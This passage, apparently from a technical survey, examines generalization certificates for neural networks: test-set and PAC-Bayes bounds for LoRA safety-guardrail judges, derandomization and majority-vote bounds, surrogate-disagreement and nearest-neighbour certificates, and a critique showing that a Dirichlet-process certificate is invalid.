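A test set can also certify the LoRA judges, which are more accurate. If holding out a tenth of the data left LoRA's error unchanged, the test-set bound would be about 20% on Egida and 15% on BeaverTails, lower than any LoRA-GT certificate on the same benchmark. LoRA might lose some accuracy with fewer examples, but on Egida it would have to lose a lot before the PAC-Bayes certificate gave the better guarantee.

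The adapted guardrail model should also be compared with the unadapted one. The unadapted model needs no description, so all 792 examples can serve as its test set. If it errs on 20% of them, the upper limit on its true error is 23.6%. An 80-bit adaptation improves on that limit only if it brings the training error below about 8%. With the 300,567 examples in BeaverTails, lowering the error from 20% to 19.3% is enough. Adapting the model can therefore improve the limit on BeaverTails, but on the small benchmarks it would have to reduce the error much more.

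### What has to stay fixed

The certificate covers one combination of prompts, generating model, system prompt and sampling settings. On BeaverTails the responses came from Alpaca-7B, on Aegis from Mistral-7B, and on Egida from a mixture of ten models. The OpenAI benchmark contains only prompts. A certificate from BeaverTails therefore bounds a judge's error on the responses of Alpaca-7B, an early, small chat model, and does not apply to a newer system. Lamb and colleagues point out that renewing a certificate for a fixed judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new system. If nobody adapted the judge to that sample, an ordinary test-set bound is enough.

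The base model must also be independent of the certification examples. It may have learned about unsafe content in general, which is why 80 bits suffice. But if its developers trained it on the benchmark, the prior depends on the data and the theorem no longer applies, as with the "prior" chosen by picking the best of a thousand coin-flippers. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of these benchmarks being in the models' training data. This is an unchecked assumption, since the benchmarks are public and the models learned from large collections of text. A new sample, collected and labelled after the base model's release, would remove the doubt.

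## From the random network to the one that is deployed

A compressed network has one fixed set of weights, so its certificate applies to the network that is deployed. With a Gaussian posterior, the certificate applies to a network that draws new weights for every prediction. Hardly anyone deploys such a network, and users instead run the one whose weights are the posterior means. It gives the same answer every time and usually makes fewer mistakes than networks sampled from the posterior, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover it.

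### Why the average does not bound the centre

The theorem's limit on R(Q) restricts how much probability Q can put on bad networks, but the network at the centre of Q can still be one of them. Suppose a network misclassifies every image when one particular weight lies within 0.01 standard deviations of its mean, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Q puts 0.8% of its probability on that range, so R(Q) is 0.8%, while the network at the centre has a risk of 100%. Real networks do not seem to behave like this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

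The certificate for Q gives a weak guarantee for a single network drawn from Q and kept. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of the draws have a risk above 20 R(Q), so a certificate of 1.6% for the stochastic network becomes 32% for the drawn one. Sharper bounds for a single draw exist, but they also hold only with high probability over the draw.

If the loss were convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that the loss at the mean weights never exceeds the mean loss, so a bound on the random network would also hold for the network with the mean weights. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) start from this case in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* and note that it excludes typical neural networks.

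### The factor of two for a majority vote

Instead of one random network, a user could let many vote. For each input, the majority vote returns the label to which Q gives the most probability. If that label is wrong, the correct one has at most half of the probability, so at least half of the networks under Q are wrong on that input. The chance of a wrong vote is therefore at most twice the average share of wrong networks:

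R(vote) ≤ 2 R(Q).

The majority vote's error is at most twice R(Q), so Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% bound for binary MNIST becomes 32.2% for the vote. The factor of two is exact only if the networks split evenly on some inputs and are all correct on the rest. For example, when R(Q) is 10%, the bound on the vote's error is 20%. The vote is never wrong if a different tenth of the networks misclassifies each image, and it is wrong on 10% of the images if all the networks misclassify the same tenth.

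A bound that also uses the variance V of the share of wrong networks can distinguish these cases. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the vote's risk is at most V/(V + (½ − R(Q))²) when R(Q) is below one half. This bound is zero in the first case but 36% in the second, where the factor of two gives a tighter bound.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the majority vote agrees with the classifier at the centre of a Gaussian posterior, because more than half of the noisy weighted sums have the same sign as the mean. Twice R(Q) therefore bounds the error of both. In networks with hidden layers the two can disagree, and taking a vote requires running many networks for every prediction.

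### Bounding the gap through smoothness

An older approach uses margins. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every input. The difference between two outputs then changes by less than γ/2, so whenever the centre misclassifies an example, the noisy networks have margins below γ/2 on it. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often the noisy networks have margins below γ/2 therefore also bounds the centre's risk. However, training examples on which the centre's margin is at most γ count as mistakes, and noise small enough to meet the condition on every input makes the divergence large.

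Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace this argument with an identity. Write w̄ for the centre. Its risk is R(Q) plus the difference R(w̄) − R(Q), and the training errors split in the same way. Applying a PAC-Bayes bound to R(Q) and rearranging gives

R(w̄) ≤ r(w̄) + penalty + [ (R(w̄) − R(Q)) − (r(w̄) − r(Q)) ],

where the penalty is the usual term containing the KL divergence. The bracket compares the effect of the noise on new data with its effect on the training data. If the loss and the network are both smooth, noise of standard deviation σ changes the average loss on any example by at most a multiple of σ². The bracket is then small and shrinks like 1/√n.

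The argument requires a loss with limited slope and curvature, so it cannot use the number of mistakes directly. For classification, Lemire Paquin and colleagues use a sum of sigmoid functions that is never less than that number. The activation functions must also be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU, and every weight has the same noise level. Reducing σ shrinks the bracket but increases the divergence.

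For linear classifiers on MNIST, the new bound was tighter than a standard bound based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For networks with one hidden layer, it was 100% at the real sample size. The comparison with a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj therefore evaluated both bounds as if MNIST had 6 billion or 100 billion images. The new bound grew more slowly with the width of the network, roughly as the width to the power 0.27 or 0.38 depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.76 and 0.46 for the margin bound. The comparison also replaced worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training, which makes the new bound look better than it is. The approach has therefore not yet given a useful guarantee for a neural network of any size.

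### Certifying a stand-in and counting disagreements

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed network f alone and certify a simpler surrogate h. If f is wrong on an input, then either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree).

Any valid certificate can bound R(h). The probability that f and h disagree does not depend on the correct labels, so one can bound it by counting disagreements on m unlabelled inputs and applying the binomial test-set bound. Both models must be fixed independently of those inputs, but the size, architecture and training method of f do not matter. A union bound accounts for the chance that either bound fails.

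The deployed networks were a convolutional network for MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. The certificates hold at 99% confidence and are averages over five runs.

| Surrogate | Certificate for the surrogate comes from | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | Test-set bound on the remaining examples | 1.79% | 17.36% |
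| Pick-To-Learn | Sample compression | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Best deliberately chosen subset | Sample compression | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Pretrained network with a compressed adapter | Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Gaussian posterior around a pretrained network | PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |

Sample compression applies to a network that can be rebuilt from a few of its training examples. The bound uses the network's errors on the other examples and includes a penalty for the choice of subset. On MNIST, about 43,200 images remained for training and certification. Choosing 1% of them gives a penalty of about 2,400 nats, so the bound on the error rate would be about 5.5% even if the network made no mistakes on the rest. Pick-To-Learn, which repeatedly adds the example that the current network does worst on, has its own, much tighter bound. A random subset carries no penalty because it involves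 no choice.

The compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates both start from networks pretrained on part of the data, as with learned priors. The compressed adapters take about 300 bits, and the Gaussian posteriors have final divergences of 4.7 and 1.6. On CIFAR-10, the adapter improved little, if at all, on the pretrained network.

The PAC-Bayes surrogate has the better certificate of the two on MNIST, 2.28% against 2.45%, but it disagrees more with the deployed network. Bazinet and colleagues attribute this to its randomness and to the sampling needed to estimate its behaviour. The sampling alone can explain much of it. With 2,000 draws of the network and the failure probability split evenly, allowing for the draws raises a measured disagreement of 1.0% to 2.0%, and also allowing for the 10,800 unlabelled images raises it to 2.5%. The published certificate adds 2.55 points for disagreement. Using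 the 150,000 draws of earlier experiments would have lowered this by about one point.

On CIFAR-10 the surrogates are less accurate than the network they stand in for. The compressed surrogate has a test error of 14.95%, so it must disagree with the deployed network on at least 9.1% of images. Even with unlimited data, the sum of its error and this disagreement could not fall below about 24%. In general, the deployed network's certificate can never be lower than the surrogate's, however accurate the deployed network is.

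### The extra data

The unlabelled images were a fifth of the training set left after setting aside a validation set. In an experiment on MNIST, using more than one to two thousand of them barely tightened the result. Since MNIST and CIFAR-10 have labels, the same images could certify the deployed network directly. At the measured test errors, the test-set bound would be about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.79% and 17.36% for the best surrogate. The method is therefore useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, which is the case Bazinet and colleagues have in mind.

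Cross-entropy needs labelled data. Its slope with respect to the predicted probability can reach 10,000 in their ten-class setting, so two models with similar probabilities could have very different losses. They therefore compare the two models' losses directly on labelled examples.

Unlabelled data can also help train the surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues did this for DistilBERT and GPT-2 models that classify Amazon reviews, training compressed surrogates on each deployed model's predictions. Because the surrogate then depends on the unlabelled inputs, its description length enters both halves of the bound. With a loss capped at 0.18, the certificates were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, against test losses of 0.012 and 0.010.

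The disagreement term is useful even without a certificate for either model. It guarantees, without any labels, that rounding the weights of the same two language models to four bits changed their error rates by at most about 2 percentage points.

### Neighbours in the last hidden layer

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the same inequality twice. They train the deployed network on all n examples, then train five more networks, each on four fifths of the data. For each of these, they build a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the majority label among the closest training examples, with distance measured in the network's last hidden layer. The bound on the deployed network's risk is the sum of three limits, each with an allowance for sampling error:

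- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the held-out fifth,
- its disagreement with the network trained on the same four fifths,
- the disagreement between that network and the deployed one, on independent unlabelled inputs.

The bound contains no KL divergence or description length. The method assumes i.i.d. data and requires five extra training runs. At 95% confidence, the certificates were 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, for residual networks with test errors of 0.6%, 4.3% and 19.4%. On CIFAR-10, the three measured terms were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the rest of the certificate is mostly allowance for sampling error.

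The nearest-neighbour step is unnecessary for the guarantee. The held-out fifth has labels, so one can use it to measure the error of the network trained on the other four fifths directly, and replace the first two terms with a single term. The result is the random-subset surrogate of Bazinet and colleagues with a larger subset. The unlabelled inputs were the standard test images, and using their labels would certify an error of at most about 4.7% for the deployed CIFAR-10 network.

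Göring and colleagues also use the three terms for diagnosis, and one of their experiments is relevant to Gaussian posteriors. They added noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on its last hidden layer still reached 84%. The final linear layer seems to be the fragile part, so its sensitivity would loosen a certificate based on weight noise.

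For networks pretrained on other data, the reported test-set bounds are 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet with DINOv2. These bounds cover the nearest-neighbour classifier, not the network's own output layer.

### A Dirichlet-process certificate

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports MNIST certificates of 8.8% to 10.3% for five networks with 100,000 to 4.2 million weights, and 16.1% for a linear classifier. The prior is a distribution over datasets instead of weights. It uses a Dirichlet process, which is a random probability distribution that updates after n examples to another Dirichlet process concentrated near the data. Training turns a dataset into weights, so the processes before and after the update each induce a distribution over networks.

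The theorem concerns the average over this induced distribution. To make one prediction, a user would draw random importance weights for the 60,000 images, mix in a tiny share of synthetic data, train a network from scratch, and use it once. This is also a stochastic network, and the theorem does not cover the single trained network whose test error the paper lists. The MNIST experiments appear to use the training errors of ordinary networks in place of the stochastic network's. Every certificate equals the listed training error plus 8.70 points.

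The constant 8.70 comes from sorting the images into 256 cells and computing the KL divergence between the prior and posterior probabilities of the cells, which is about 900 nats. The proof correctly uses the fact that applying a function cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. But sorting images into cells is also a function, so the divergence between the cell probabilities is a lower bound on the divergence between the processes, and the proof needs an upper bound. The divergence between the processes is in fact infinite, because distributions drawn from the posterior put positive probability on the exact training images, while those drawn from the prior, which has a continuous base distribution, almost surely put none there.

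The theorem cannot be right as stated, because it gives a false certificate when the labels are random. The cell counts depend only on the images, so the penalty stays at 8.70 points whatever the labels are. A network that memorised 60,000 random labels would receive a certificate of 8.7%, although its error on new images would be 90%. The theorem also allows a single cell, which would reduce the penalty to 0.9 points. Its certificates are therefore not valid guarantees for either the stochastic or the deployed network.

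Vashishtha contrasts these numbers with a conventional Gaussian bound, which is 148% at 101,770 weights and 947% at 4.2 million. This bound gives every weight a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a posterior with standard deviation 0.048, the largest noise that lowers accuracy by at most 3%. The smaller standard deviation adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, even if every mean stays at 0. With 60,000 examples, the square-root bound therefore passes 100% at about 47,000 weights.

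Dziugaite and Roy trained the prior variance, centred the prior on the initial weights and gave each weight its own noise level. Their posteriors had a KL divergence from the prior of only 0.004 to 0.018 nats per weight, which is why their certified error bounds stayed at 16% to 22% with up to 2.4 million weights. The baseline's bound is vacuous because its prior is about twenty times as wide as its posterior. Giving the prior a standard deviation of 0.048 would remove the noise's entire contribution to the KL divergence.
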